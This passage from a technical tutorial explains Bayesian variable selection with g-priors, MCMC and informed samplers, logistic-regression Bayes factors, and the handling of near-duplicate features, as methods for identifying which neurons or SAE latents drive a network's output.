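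A prior with a small expected set size avoids the drift. With an expected size of five, J's odds against the empty set are 0.14, close to the 0.17 under the size-uniform prior, and singular sets with a Bayes factor of 1 have a negligible share of the posterior. Under Maruyama and George's formula, the singular sets' share might not stay small even with this prior. If a set's largest singular value is twice the geometric mean of its singular values, its Bayes factor on 100 prompts can be as high as 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹.

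## Can the right features be found, and at what computing cost?

Excluding the singular sets still leaves far too many of the 2^p feature sets to score one by one. García-Donato and Martínez-Beneito point out that for p = 40, writing all the sets down in binary would take 5 terabytes. For 32,768 features, the number of sets has 9,865 digits. Even with a tight limit on set size, scoring every set can take too long. At a million sets a second, a computer could score every pair in nine minutes and every set of three in 68 days, but the sets of four would take about 1,500 years.

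Statisticians therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the feature sets. They design the walk so that in the long run it spends time at each set in proportion to the set's posterior probability. The g-prior suits this method because it gives a closed form for the Bayes factor, and each step needs only one new Bayes factor.

### Adding, deleting and swapping features

Yang, Wainwright and Jordan (2015), in *On the Computational Complexity of High-Dimensional Bayesian Variable Selection*, analyze a simple version of the walk:

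1. Start from any feature set S, such as the empty set.
2. Toss a coin. On heads, pick one of the p candidates at random, and add it to S if it is absent or delete it if it is present. On tails, swap a random feature in S for a random one outside it. (If S is empty, do nothing.)
3. Call the result S′ and compute its Bayes factor. Move to S′ with the probability given below, and otherwise stay at S.
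4. Record the current set, even if it hasn't changed, and go back to step 2.

$$\text{probability of moving} = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\mathrm{BF}(S')\,P(S')}{\mathrm{BF}(S)\,P(S)}\right\}$$

P(S) is the prior probability of S. The rule uses only a ratio, so it doesn't require adding up the scores of all 2^p sets.

Neuron J illustrates why the sampler spends time at each set in proportion to its probability. Under the size-uniform prior with 32,768 candidates, the set {J} is 0.17 times as probable as the empty set. The sampler is as likely to propose adding J when at the empty set as it is to propose deleting J when at {J}. It accepts 17% of the additions and all of the deletions, so it spends 0.17 times as long at {J} as at the empty set.

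The coin toss is inefficient, though. At the empty set, the sampler proposes J once in 65,536 steps and usually rejects it, so a direct move to {J} takes about 390,000 steps on average. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Dimension-Free Mixing for High-Dimensional Bayesian Variable Selection*, instead choose the type of move first, with probabilities of 40% for an addition, 40% for a deletion and 20% for a swap. This makes deletions much more common than under the coin toss. To keep the long-run proportions the same, the rule multiplies the ratio by the probability of proposing S from S′, divided by that of proposing S′ from S. For J this correction is 32,768, so the sampler accepts J whenever it is proposed, and the average wait falls to about 82,000 steps.

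### Reading the samples

The researcher discards the early steps, which still depend on the starting set, and summarizes the rest. A feature's inclusion probability is the share of recorded sets that contain it. The most probable set is the visited set with the highest product of Bayes factor and prior probability, so the researcher can find it without counting visits. A third summary is the set of features with inclusion probabilities above 1/2. García-Donato and Martínez-Beneito cite theory suggesting that this set predicts better than the most probable one.

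The last two summaries can disagree completely. Suppose that 1,000 recorded sets consist of {D} 400 times, {A, B} 300 times and {A, C} 300 times. The most probable set is {D}. But A has an inclusion probability of 0.6 and D only 0.4, so the features above 1/2 form the set {A}, which the sampler never visited. (If two features are near copies, they can also split the probability so that neither reaches 1/2.)

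If the M recorded sets were independent draws, the standard error of an inclusion probability P would be √(P(1−P)/M), which is at most 0.005 for 10,000 draws. That is accurate enough for the top of a ranking. But a feature with a true probability of 0.001 would appear about 10 times, give or take 3, so the order of the thousands of features at the bottom would be mostly due to chance. Successive sets also differ by at most one or two features, so 10,000 steps estimate P only as precisely as a far smaller number of independent draws would.

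Some statisticians ignore the visit counts and add up the exact scores of the distinct sets visited, because the sampler rarely returns to the same set in such a huge space. García-Donato and Martínez-Beneito defend the counts, which give unbiased estimates once the sampler has settled down, whereas searches that steer toward features that already look probable can give biased ones. The two researchers compared both approaches with exact answers for ozone data with 35 candidate variables, and the counts generally did better.

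### How strong a feature has to be

Sampling gives the posterior, but the posterior may not favor the right features. Yang and colleagues work out when it does, for outputs that really come from a linear model. They use a g-prior with g of the order of p^(2α), and this prior over feature sets:

$$P(S) \propto p^{-\kappa q} \quad \text{for } q \le s_0, \qquad P(S) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

This prior penalizes each feature by a factor of p^κ, and the g-prior penalizes it by a further factor of about p^α. The combined penalty must be large enough that α + κ exceeds a constant of at least 2. No set can have more than s₀ features, although the result below also holds without this limit.

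Under several conditions, the posterior probability of exactly the right set is then at least 1 − c/p for some constant c, with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows. Statisticians call this selection consistency. The main condition is that every real feature, scaled to a standard deviation of about 1, has a coefficient of at least

$$C\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}}$$

With 32,768 candidates and 500 examples, √(log p / n) is 0.14. The theorem does not give the constant C, but C must exceed 1, because the largest estimated coefficient among 32,768 useless features would typically be about 0.19σ. C also grows with the penalty on each feature. In simulations based on those of Yang and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues use a total penalty of p^3.5 per feature. If σ is known and the features are uncorrelated, this penalty alone makes C about 2.6 and the threshold 0.38σ. J's coefficient is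 0.5σ, so J would pass with 500 examples, but with 100 examples the threshold is 0.85σ and J would fail.

More examples help much more than fewer candidates. Quadrupling n halves the threshold, but halving p lowers it by only about 3%.

The other conditions are harder to meet with activations. No small set of features can be close to collinear, there must be few real features, and the rest must have a negligible combined effect. As Zhou and colleagues describe the theory, the cap s₀ can be at most n/(32 log p), which is 1.5 features for 500 examples and 32,768 candidates. The method can work well outside this limit, since Yang and colleagues' simulations use a cap of 100, but the theorem doesn't cover an output that depends on hundreds of neurons.

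The theorem also covers the case where every feature is weak. The posterior then concentrates on the empty set, again with a probability of at least 1 − c/p. So when the posterior under this prior strongly favors the empty set, the network may still be using many features whose effects are too small to outweigh the penalty for including them.

### How long the sampler takes

The mixing time is the number of steps after which the sampler's position follows the posterior to within a chosen error ε, even from the worst starting set. Yang and colleagues prove that it is at most

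$$c_1\, p\, s_0^2\,\big[c_2\,\alpha\,(n+s_0)\log p + \log(1/\epsilon) + 2\big]$$

when the features are either all clearly above the threshold or all clearly below it. The bound is nearly proportional to p, whereas the number of sets doubles with each new candidate. It is still too loose for planning. With 32,768 candidates, 500 examples and a cap of 10 features, it comes to about 17 billion steps before the unknown constants. In their simulations, most runs settled within 20p steps, which would be about 650,000 here.

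Those simulations had ten real features, with coefficients of ±2 or ±3 times σ√(log p/n), multiplied by a signal level between 0.5 and 3. The researchers set g to p³ and generated 20 datasets for each setting. On each dataset they ran six samplers, three starting near the empty set and three starting at the true set, and checked whether the samplers agreed. These are the results for 500 examples and 5,000 candidates. The first figure in each pair is for independent features, and the second is for features with a correlation of 0.37 between neighbors. The explained variation is calculated from the researchers' formulas.

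| Signal level | Variation the real features explain | Most probable set found | Datasets where the samplers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% / 14% | the empty set | 100% / 100% |
| 1 | 53% / 39% | neither the empty nor the true set | 100% / 15% |
| 2 | 82% / 72% | the true set | 100% / 100% |
| 3 | 91% / 85% | the true set | 100% / 100% |

At the lowest level, the empty set has more than 10⁶⁴ times the posterior probability of a set of ten independent features that together explain 22% of the variation, mostly because of the penalty for adding features. At level 1, the samplers quickly agree on a set if the features are independent, but it isn't the true one. If the features are correlated, the samplers usually fail to agree. The correlated case is harder partly because most neighboring features in this design have coefficients of opposite sign, so the correlation cancels some of the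 signal.

With 1,000 candidates instead of 5,000, the samplers agreed on 95% of the correlated datasets at level 1 and 80% at level 2. With 1,000 examples they agreed in every setting, although at level 1 the most probable set was still not the true one. Network features probably resemble the level-1 datasets most, because their effects are likely to range from strong to negligible with no clear gap, and the bound on the mixing time doesn't cover this case.

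### Why a clear answer can be slow to find

A sampler can be extremely slow even if the posterior puts nearly all its probability on one set. Yang and colleagues prove this with an example in which y is pure noise, p equals n and there is no cap on set size. The posterior correctly concentrates on the empty set. But the set of all n features fits perfectly, and deleting any one of them makes the fit imperfect. With a large g, this loss of fit outweighs the reduction in the penalty for set size, so a sampler that starts from the full set can stay there for a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. A cap on set size prevents this.

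Pairs of features that matter only together create another trap, which a cap does not remove. Suppose that neurons U and V have a correlation of 0.9 and the output follows their difference. On 100 prompts, the pair explains 50% of the variation, but each neuron alone explains only 2.5%. With g = 100 and the size-uniform prior over 32,768 candidates, the odds are:

| Feature set | Bayes factor | Posterior odds against the empty set |
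|---|---|---|
| {U} or {V} | 0.34 each | 0.00001 each |
| {U, V} | 4.8 × 10¹² | 9,000 |

The pair is by far the better explanation, but the sampler has to pass through {U} or {V} to reach it. If the sampler is at the empty set most of the time, it is at {U} or {V} for about one step in 48,000, and each of those steps has a one in 65,536 chance of proposing the missing partner. Finding the pair therefore takes about three billion steps. Zhou and colleagues' program took 41 seconds to run 100,000 ordinary steps with 5,000 candidates. At that speed, the search would take two weeks.

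### Informed samplers

An informed sampler scores every possible addition or deletion of a feature, then proposes high-scoring changes more often. Zhou and colleagues show that a naive version can get stuck where the plain sampler does not. Suppose features 1 and 2 are both strong, and the sampler currently has no features selected. It proposes adding feature 1. With only feature 1 selected, though, it would almost always propose adding feature 2 and almost never propose deleting feature 1. The acceptance rule divides the probability of the reverse proposal by that of the forward one, so the sampler repeatedly proposes adding feature 1 and rejects the change because the reverse proposal is so unlikely.

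They solve this by choosing the type of move first and keeping each proposal's weight between fixed limits. In one version, an addition's weight is its posterior ratio, but never less than 1/p or more than p. They prove that, under conditions similar to those of Yang and colleagues and for large enough n, a sampler of this kind has a mixing time of at most 800 times the larger of nκ₁/c₁ and 3s₀. Here κ₁ is their name for α, and c₁ is a constant of at least 4. The number of candidates does not appear in this bound, but each step takes longer because the sampler must score about p sets.

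With 1,000 examples and 5,000 correlated candidates, an informed step took about 12 times as long as a plain one, but the informed sampler needed far fewer steps. At signal level 3, it typically reached the best set in 20 steps and 0.1 seconds, while the plain sampler took 51,000 steps and 21 seconds. At level 2, the informed sampler found the best known set in 89 of 100 datasets and the plain sampler in 42. An earlier informed method without limits on the weights found the best known set in none of the 100 datasets at level 3. For U and V, an informed sampler would propose one neuron almost as soon as it reached the other, which would cut the search from two weeks to about an hour.

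Zhou and colleagues also tried both samplers on genetic data with about as many candidates per example as a small SAE study: 5,418 people and 328,129 genetic variants. The output was an eye measurement relevant to glaucoma. Each of the five plain runs took a million steps and about seven hours. The table gives the inclusion probabilities of four variants that earlier studies had linked to eye traits:

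| Variant | Five plain runs | Range over 15 informed runs |
|---|---|---|
| rs1063192 | 0, 0.73, 0.31, 0.75, 0.33 | 0.84 to 1 |
| rs10483727 | 0.48, 0.15, 0, 0.85, 0 | 0.31 to 1 |
| rs2275241 | 0.38, 0, 0, 0, 0.43 | 0.49 to 0.57 |
| rs4901977 | 0.49, 0.24, 0.68, 0, 0.21 | 0 to 0.70 |

The plain runs are useless for ranking these variants. The informed runs are steadier, except for the last variant, which is correlated with rs10483727. They also had an advantage, because the researchers used the plain runs to list the variants that the informed sampler scored at each step. The researchers expect a list based on simple one-variant regressions to work about as well.

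### Two methods from 2026

Two recent methods can each handle more than 90,000 candidates in at most a little over an hour, though neither uses a g-prior. Chung (2026), in *A Symmetric Random Scan Collapsed Gibbs Sampler for Fully Bayesian Variable Selection*, gives the coefficients a prior with heavier tails than a normal distribution. The sampler is "collapsed" because it integrates out the coefficients before choosing features, as the g-prior formula does. In each round, it picks several hundred features and draws each one's status, in or out, from its exact probability given all the others, rather than proposing and rejecting moves. It more often picks features that correlate with y, but this does not bias the result because the picking probabilities stay fixed throughout the run.

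Even a fast sampler can need too much memory to be practical. Many samplers store the products of every pair of columns, which takes 80 gigabytes for 100,000 features. Chung computes the products when they are needed and stores little more than the activation matrix, which takes 400 megabytes for 500 examples. The same approach would work for a g-prior.

In Chung's simulations, the sampler found all ten real features in every dataset, and selecting features with an inclusion probability above 1/2 added at most 0.2 useless ones on average. This was an easy test because the real features explained 75% or 88% of the variation. A gene dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 candidate genes is closer to what an interpretability researcher would face. Only one of those genes had an inclusion probability above 1/2, at 0.87, and the next highest was 0.41.

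*Revisiting Bayesian Variable Selection via Optimization* (Duan, 2026) replaces sampling with optimization. Each feature's coefficient has its own prior width, and the algorithm searches for the widths that make the data most probable. The widths for useless features shrink to a minimum, which pushes their coefficients nearly to zero. Duan proves that the algorithm reaches the best solution if there are no worse solutions of a certain kind where it could stop, but this condition is hard to check in advance.

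One drug-discovery dataset has 1,150 compounds and 91,598 yes-or-no features, which resemble sparse latents more than gene measurements do. The algorithm clearly kept 26 of these features and left 91,568 tied at the minimum, so it produces a shortlist but no inclusion probabilities or full ranking. Duan suggests using the solution as a starting point for a sampler.

| Method | Examples | Candidates | Time |
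|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampler, 100,000 steps | 1,000 | 5,000 | 41 seconds |
| Informed sampler, 2,000 steps | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10 seconds |
| Plain sampler, 1 million steps | 5,418 | 328,129 | 7 hours |
| Informed sampler with a shortlist | 5,418 | 328,129 | 49–83 minutes |
| Chung | 500 | 10,000 | 3.5 minutes |
| Chung | 500 | 100,000 | 60–75 minutes |
| Duan | 200 | 5,000 | under 2.3 seconds |
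| Duan, on a graphics processor | 1,150 | 91,598 | 9 minutes |

A typical SAE study, with 32,768 latents and a few hundred prompts, falls well within this range, so computing time is a smaller obstacle than weak features or the risk of a stuck sampler.

### Checking a run

The most useful check is to run the sampler several times from very different starting sets, such as the empty set, a random set and the features that correlate most with y. Yang and colleagues compare runs with the Gelman–Rubin factor, which is close to 1 when a quantity varies no more between runs than within them. They apply it to R² and count a factor below 1.5 as success. R² is not enough for a ranking, because two runs can settle on different feature sets that fit equally well, so the researcher should compare each feature's inclusion probability across runs.

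A high acceptance rate does not guarantee reliable results. The plain sampler accepted 27% of its moves on the genetic data, yet its runs disagreed badly. A more informative measure is the effective sample size, an estimate of how many independent draws the recorded sets are equivalent to. With four runs that each have an effective sample size of 200, the standard error of an inclusion probability is at most about 0.02.

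Chung recommends that a sampler consider each real feature at least 1,000 times. A feature like J among 32,768 candidates would need about 6.4 million single-feature updates by that method's formula, or about 13,000 rounds of 500 updates each.

The closed form also lets the researcher compute the exact posterior ratio of any two sets, which most Bayesian models don't allow, and compare it with the ratio of their visit counts. If one set is three times as probable as another but the sampler visited it half as often, the run was too short. The researcher can also easily test the program on 20 features, since a computer can score all 1,048,576 sets in about a second at the speed assumed earlier.

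None of these checks can detect a good set that every run has missed. The researcher can test for such misses by keeping the real activation matrix, simulating an output from a few known features plus noise, and seeing whether the sampler finds those features. At least one of these tests should use a pair like U and V.

If the runs still disagree, the researcher should report the range for each feature. Of the five plain runs on the genetic data, two never included the variant rs10483727 and another gave it an inclusion probability of 0.85. The average of 0.30 alone would make the variant look moderately promising.

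## What if the output is a class label and not a number?

Most probes predict a class, such as harmful or harmless, so y is 1 or 0 for each prompt. Logistic regression adds up the features as linear regression does, but treats the sum α + x_i·β as the logarithm of the odds that example i belongs to class 1. It then picks the coefficients that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, where the probability that label i is 1 is

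$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha + x_i\cdot\beta)}}$$

The Bayes factor had a closed form because the log-likelihood and the log-prior were both quadratic in β. The logistic log-likelihood is not quadratic, so the integral over β has no closed form, and the researcher has to approximate it.

### Replacing X'X with an information matrix

In linear regression, X'X/σ² measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the coefficients move away from their best values. Statisticians call such a matrix the information matrix, and Zellner's prior covariance is g times its inverse. Logistic regression has one too:

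$$I(\beta) = X'DX, \qquad D = \mathrm{diag}\big(\mu_i(1-\mu_i)\big)$$

A prompt with a predicted probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25, and one with a predicted probability of 0.99 gets about 0.01, because a confident prediction barely changes when the coefficients do. Since the predicted probabilities depend on the coefficients, the weights do too, and the coefficients are unknown when the researcher sets the prior.

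One solution is to compute the matrix at β = 0, where no feature matters. Sabanés Bové and Held (2011), in *Hyper-g Priors for Generalized Linear Models*, do this with every probability at 1/2. All the weights are then 1/4, so the prior is

$$\beta \mid g \sim N\big(0,\; 4g\,(X'X)^{-1}\big)$$

Like Zellner's prior, this one corresponds to an imaginary experiment on the same inputs, in this case one in which every outcome is halfway between the two classes. Held and colleagues later replaced the 4 with a value that depends on the class balance. If 10% of the labels are positive, the value is 1/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 11.

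Li and Clyde compute the matrix at the maximum-likelihood estimate β̂ instead. Their prior matches the shape of the likelihood where the likelihood is highest, but it uses the labels to do so.

### The approximate Bayes factors

Both methods rely on a Laplace approximation, which replaces the logarithm of the integrand with a parabola that has the same peak and the same curvature at that peak, so the integral becomes that of a normal density. Sabanés Bové and Held apply it to the coefficients and integrate over g numerically. For 128 feature sets in a diabetes dataset with 532 people, their log marginal likelihoods differed from estimates based on long simulations by no more than about 0.02. *Laplace Approximation in High-dimensional Bayesian Regression* (2015) gives error bounds that hold for all small feature sets at once, even when candidate features outnumber examples.

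The method is slow, though. In a search over transformed variables, their program scored 11 to 22 models a second on the processors of the time, so 100,000 steps would take one to three hours.

Li and Clyde's choice of matrix gives a formula:

$$\mathrm{BF} \approx e^{z/2}\,\sqrt{\frac{J_0}{J}}\;(1+g)^{-q/2}\; e^{-Q/(2(1+g))}$$

Here z is twice the gain in maximum log-likelihood over the empty set, and Q is β̂'I(β̂)β̂, with the features suitably centred. J₀ is the sum of the weights μ_i(1 − μ_i) under the empty set, and J is the same sum under the feature set. As a function of u = 1/(1+g), the formula has the shape of a gamma density, so many mixtures of g-priors also give explicit formulas.

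Suppose an SAE latent fires on 31 of 50 harmful prompts and 9 of 50 harmless ones. If the feature records only whether the latent fires, z is 21.1, Q is 18.3, J₀ is 25 and J is 20.0. With g = 100, the Bayes factor is about 3,800 under Li and Clyde's prior. Under the prior based on β = 0, numerical integration gives about 4,300. Most of the difference is because Li and Clyde's prior is 15% wider here.

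Each method loses some of the g-prior's convenience. The score no longer depends only on n, q and R², and every feature set needs its own iterative fit. The prior based on β = 0 also loses the simple formula, while the one based on β̂ now depends on the labels.

The choice of g can matter more than the choice of matrix. Li and Clyde simulated 100 datasets, each with 500 examples and 100 independent candidate features, five of them real. With g = n, the true set ranked first in 72 datasets when all sets had equal prior probability and in 55 under the size-uniform prior. With the hyper-g/n mixture, it ranked first in none under the equal prior and in three under the size-uniform prior. The mixture favored sets averaging about 70 features under the equal prior and close to 100 under the size-uniform prior, which gives the full set as much probability as the empty one. A cap on set size would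 rule out such large sets.

### When the features separate the classes

Three prompts and two features show a problem that linear regression doesn't have:

| | A | B | Label | 3 − 2A − 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | harmful | 1 |
| Prompt 2 | 0 | 1 | harmful | 1 |
| Prompt 3 | 1 | 1 | harmless | −1 |

The sum in the last column is positive for exactly the harmful prompts, so the two features separate the classes. The probability of the three labels is 0.39 with these coefficients, 0.98 if we multiply them all by 5, and 0.9999 if we multiply them all by 10. It keeps rising as the multiplier grows, so no finite coefficients maximize it.

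Other labels would not help, because the model can give the three prompts any scores a, b and c, with α = a + b − c, β_A = c − b and β_B = c − a. As in linear regression, n − 1 features and an intercept can usually match any scores for n examples exactly, so they can separate the classes however the examples are labelled.

Smaller sets can separate the classes too. If coin tosses decide the labels of 100 prompts, the chance of separation is about 4% with 40 features, 50% with 49 and 99% with 60, by a counting argument. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, prove that for normally distributed features this rise becomes a sharp threshold in large samples.

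When latents are sparse, one feature is enough to make a coefficient estimate infinite. If a latent fires on five of 100 prompts and all five are harmful, raising its coefficient always improves the fit, even though the other 95 prompts include both classes. Among latents that are unrelated to the class and fire on exactly five prompts, about one in 18 would fire on only one class by chance.

Under complete separation, Li and Clyde's weights all go to zero, the prior becomes infinitely wide, and the formula has no finite value. Software may still print a number because it stops after finitely many steps. For a latent that fires on all 50 harmful prompts and no others, stopping at a coefficient of 40 instead of 20 multiplies the Bayes factor by about 150.

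The prior based on β = 0 still gives a finite answer, because its width doesn't depend on β̂. For {A, B} with g = 3, the Bayes factor is 2.2 for every labelling that includes both classes. Independent normal priors with fixed widths also work. Heavy-tailed priors such as the Cauchy are riskier, because the coefficients may then have no finite posterior mean.

That 2.2 differs from the linear case, where a set of n − 1 features always has a Bayes factor of exactly 1. With n − 1 features, the prior gives every prompt its own independent score, so the Bayes factor depends only on g and the number of prompts in each class. For 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts with g = 100, it is about 12.6. The Bayes factor exceeds 1 because widely spread scores let more intercept values fit the class counts, and the flat prior on the intercept includes them all. If singular sets are given the same prior through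 a generalized inverse, the smaller sets need an average Bayes factor of about 4,200 to match them under the size-uniform prior, instead of 330, which strengthens the case for excluding singular sets.

More data won't necessarily remove the prior's influence on large sets of features. Sáenz and Sur (2026), in *Characterizing Finite-Dimensional Posterior Marginals in High-Dimensional GLMs via Leave-One-Out*, show that this influence persists in the limit when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. Their proof assumes independent normal features and independent priors, not a g-prior.

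*Comparing Variable Selection and Model Averaging Methods for Logistic Regression* (Sekulovski, Bartoš and colleagues, 2025) compared 28 methods in simulations based on 11 real datasets. Without separation, the benchmark rule, g = max(n, p²), did best. With separation, the lasso and related penalties were the most stable. A g-prior with local empirical Bayes was competitive in both cases. Firth's method, a penalty designed to keep the estimates finite, failed in 29.7% of runs with separation. The overall ranking of methods was based on errors in coefficients and predictions, so it is only an indirect guide to how well they rank features.

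### Conjugate priors

A conjugate prior has the same mathematical form as the likelihood, so it avoids the mismatch between a normal prior and yes-or-no labels. In June 2026, Filippozzi, Urteaga and Agostinelli (2026), in *Conjugate priors for Bayesian Variable Selection in exponential family Generalized Linear Models*, combined such a prior with a sampler that switches features in and out. For logistic regression, the prior is

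$$p(\beta) \propto \prod_{i=1}^n \left[\mu_i^{\xi_i}(1-\mu_i)^{1-\xi_i}\right]^{a}$$

where ξ_i is an imaginary outcome for example i and a is its weight relative to a real one. The posterior has the same form, with weight 1 + a and outcome (y_i + aξ_i)/(1 + a). If every ξ_i is 1/2 and a is 0.01, a label of 1 becomes 0.995 and a label of 0 becomes 0.005. In the three-prompt example, the most probable scores are then ±5.3 instead of infinite. The prior of Sabanés Bové and Held is the normal approximation to this one, with a = 1/g. They chose the approximation because the conjugate prior's normalizing constant is unknown, and Filippozzi and colleagues still need a Laplace approximation and resampling to get around that.

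The logistic simulations used 10 candidate features and at least 500 examples, with ten datasets per setting. The method identified the real features with high accuracy and estimated coefficients about as well as an existing Bayesian selection method. On 740 heart-disease records, its balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.80 or 0.81 for the four other methods tested.

None of this tests the method when features outnumber examples. The consistency theorem allows more candidate features than examples, but it assumes that finite maximum-likelihood estimates exist, which rules out separation. In the logistic simulations, the researchers drew the imaginary outcomes from a standard normal distribution, so many were below 0 or above 1. With n − 1 features and an intercept, such values would make the prior improper.

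### Treating the labels as numbers

A tempting shortcut is to put the 0s and 1s into the linear formula. Rossell, Abril and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Approximate Laplace approximations for scalable model selection*, provide a more principled version. They expand the logistic log-likelihood around β = 0 instead of around its peak, which turns the problem into least squares on the rescaled labels 4y − 2 (that is, −2 and 2) with a known noise variance of 4. With balanced classes and the prior based on β = 0, this gives

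$$\ln \mathrm{BF} \approx \frac{g}{1+g}\cdot\frac{nR^2}{2} - \frac q2\ln(1+g)$$

The table compares the methods on three latents, again with 50 prompts in each class and g = 100. The "deviance formula" is an approximation by Held and colleagues that uses only z, q and g.

| Method | Fires on 31 harmful, 9 harmless | Fires on 5 harmful, 0 harmless | Fires on 50 harmful, 0 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
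| Prior based on β = 0, numerical integration | 4,300 | 15 | 10²⁹ |
| Li and Clyde | 3,800 | 3.7, with an improper prior | no finite value |
| Deviance formula | 3,300 | 3.5 | 10²⁹ |
| 0/1 labels in the linear formula | 6,100 | 1.4 | 10⁹⁸ |
| Rossell and colleagues | 2,200 | 1.3 | 3 × 10²⁰ |

The shortcuts are good enough for the first latent. They miss most of the evidence for the second, because a latent that fires on five prompts can have an R² of at most about 0.05, however reliable it is. For the third, the linear formula greatly overstates the evidence because it lets the noise variance shrink to zero. With 100 yes-or-no labels, the evidence can favor one model over coin tossing by a factor of at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

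Rossell and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation can greatly underestimate the marginal likelihood when the signal is strong. They prove that it still converges to a single best set of features as data accumulate. That set can differ from the set selected by exact calculation, although the two often matched in their examples.

Treating labels as numbers is therefore defensible for a first search when the classes are roughly balanced, the latents fire often and no set predicts the labels almost perfectly. The researcher should then rescore the leading sets with logistic regression. For rare latents, logistic regression is better from the start.

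### Using the logit difference instead

If the class is the network's own answer, the researcher can replace the label with the logit difference behind it. The closed form then applies again, separation is no longer a problem, and each prompt provides more information. Suppose neuron J and the logit difference are jointly normal, and J accounts for 20% of the variation in the difference. Recording only which answer has the higher logit, with the answers evenly split, would reduce that share to about 13%. In the linear formula, J's Bayes factor would drop from 5,500 to about 80.

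The substitution is not defensible if people supplied the labels and the question is which features track them. The network may misclassify some prompts, and features that explain its mistakes would then count as successes.

Even for the network's own answers, using the logit difference can give high scores to features that don't help predict which answer the network gives. If the difference is near 10 on some "yes" prompts and near 20 on others, a feature can score highly by explaining that gap, although the answer is the same on all of them. A plot of the logit differences would show how much they vary within each answer. If they form two tight clusters, one for each answer, the logit difference and the label carry nearly the same information. If they vary widely within each answer, the researcher should use the logit difference only to study how strongly the network favors an answer, and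 the label to study which answer it gives.

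## What happens when features are near copies of one another?

If neuron J accounts for 20% of the variation in a logit difference on 200 prompts and g is 200, its Bayes factor is about 270 million. Even with 32,768 candidates and the size-uniform prior, the odds are about 8,400 to one in favor of {J} over the empty set. Now suppose another neuron has exactly the same activations as J on all 200 prompts. The two neurons have the same Bayes factor and the same prior probability, so each gets an inclusion probability of about 1/2, even though the equation almost certainly needs one of them. (Sets that contain both barely matter, because the prior makes the pair about 16,000 times less probable than {J}.)

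With ten copies, each gets an inclusion probability of about 1/10. A list of features with probabilities above 1/2 would leave out the whole group, and a ranking could put much weaker features above it. For example, if we consider only the ten copies and a neuron that is uncorrelated with J and explains only 8.4% of the variation, the neuron would get about 0.2. *Optimal predictive model selection* describes an extreme case in which all the features are nearly perfectly correlated with each other and with the output. Each one's inclusion probability can then fall below 1/2, which leaves an empty set that predicts very badly, although any single feature would predict well.

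Inclusion probabilities also don't show which features can replace each other. *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four features. Features 1 and 2 are identical, as are 3 and 4, and the output depends on one feature from each pair. The posterior puts about 1/4 on each of {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, so all four inclusion probabilities are about 1/2. They would also be 1/2 if the posterior were split equally between {1, 2} and {3, 4}, which would mean that the output depends on both features from one pair and neither from the other.

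### Large coefficients with opposite signs

Features that are similar but not identical raise a further question, which is what the prior assumes about their coefficients. Take two neurons with a correlation of 0.95, each with a standard deviation of 1, and set g equal to the number of prompts. The g-prior's covariance for their coefficients is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-0.95^2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.95\\ -0.95 & 1\end{pmatrix} \approx \sigma^2\begin{pmatrix}10.3 & -9.7\\ -9.7 & 10.3\end{pmatrix}$$

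Under the g-prior, each coefficient has a standard deviation of 3.2σ, compared with σ if the neurons were uncorrelated, and the two coefficients have a 90% chance of having opposite signs. This is because raising one coefficient and lowering the other by the same amount hardly changes the predictions, so the data give only an imprecise estimate of the difference between them. The least-squares estimate of the difference has 39 times the variance of the estimate of the sum, and the g-prior has the same ratio of variances.

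As a belief about two similar neurons, this seems odd, which is why Maruyama and George changed the prior. The obvious alternative is to give the coefficients independent normal priors with variance σ². The table compares the two priors on 100 prompts when the pair explains 20% of the variation:

| Feature set and prior | Output follows the sum | Output follows the difference |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron, either prior | 4,100 | 0.13 |
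| Both neurons, g-prior | 550 | 550 |
| Both neurons, independent prior | 1,700 | 240 |

The g-prior gives the pair the same score in both columns because its wide variance for the difference exactly offsets how little the difference varies across prompts, so the score depends only on fit. The independent prior favors the sum by a factor of seven, which assumes without evidence that similar neurons push the output the same way. That assumption may be right for some networks, but a researcher should make it deliberately. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) let the data determine whether to shrink the coefficients of correlated features together or keep them apart in *Bayesian inference in high-dimensional linear models using an empirical correlation-adaptive prior*.

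When the output depends on the sum of the two neurons, a model with one neuron scores better than a model with both, so near copies split the probability much as exact copies do. More prompts can help tell near copies apart, though. If the output depends only on the first neuron, and that neuron explains 20% of the variation, its share of the pair's probability is 0.76 with 100 prompts and 0.92 with 200. If the correlation is 0.99, its share is only 0.56 with 100 prompts, and it takes about 960 prompts to reach 0.92.

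### Does the number of copies change the score?

*The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (Barbieri, Berger and colleagues, 2018) shows that, with a generalized inverse, adding exact copies of a feature to a set doesn't change the set's g-prior score. On 100 prompts, J scores 5,500 alone or with nine copies. Under the independent prior, the set of ten scores about 2,000, even though it can make only the same predictions as J alone.

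The same is not true of near copies, although the paper says it is. Two columns with a correlation of 0.9999 are still linearly independent, so they count as two. The paper's proof models near copies by adding a small distinct pattern, multiplied by ε, to each column, but it then puts ε in X'X where the multiplication gives ε². J and an exact copy score 5,500, but J and a near copy score about 550 unless the tiny difference between them improves the fit. Software that treats almost identical columns as identical can therefore change a set's score tenfold, depending on its rounding tolerance.

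### Are network features like this?

Measurements on networks show several kinds of redundancy, not all of which produce near copies. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examined six neurons that help a model use "an" before a vowel. In the six layers that contain them, the researchers switched off every other MLP neuron except some that are always on. They then tried all 64 combinations of the six on 100 prompts and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The divergence was 4.56 with none of the six neurons on, 0.68 with only the most important one and 0.06 with all six. Adding any one of four other neurons to the most important one brought it below 0.5.

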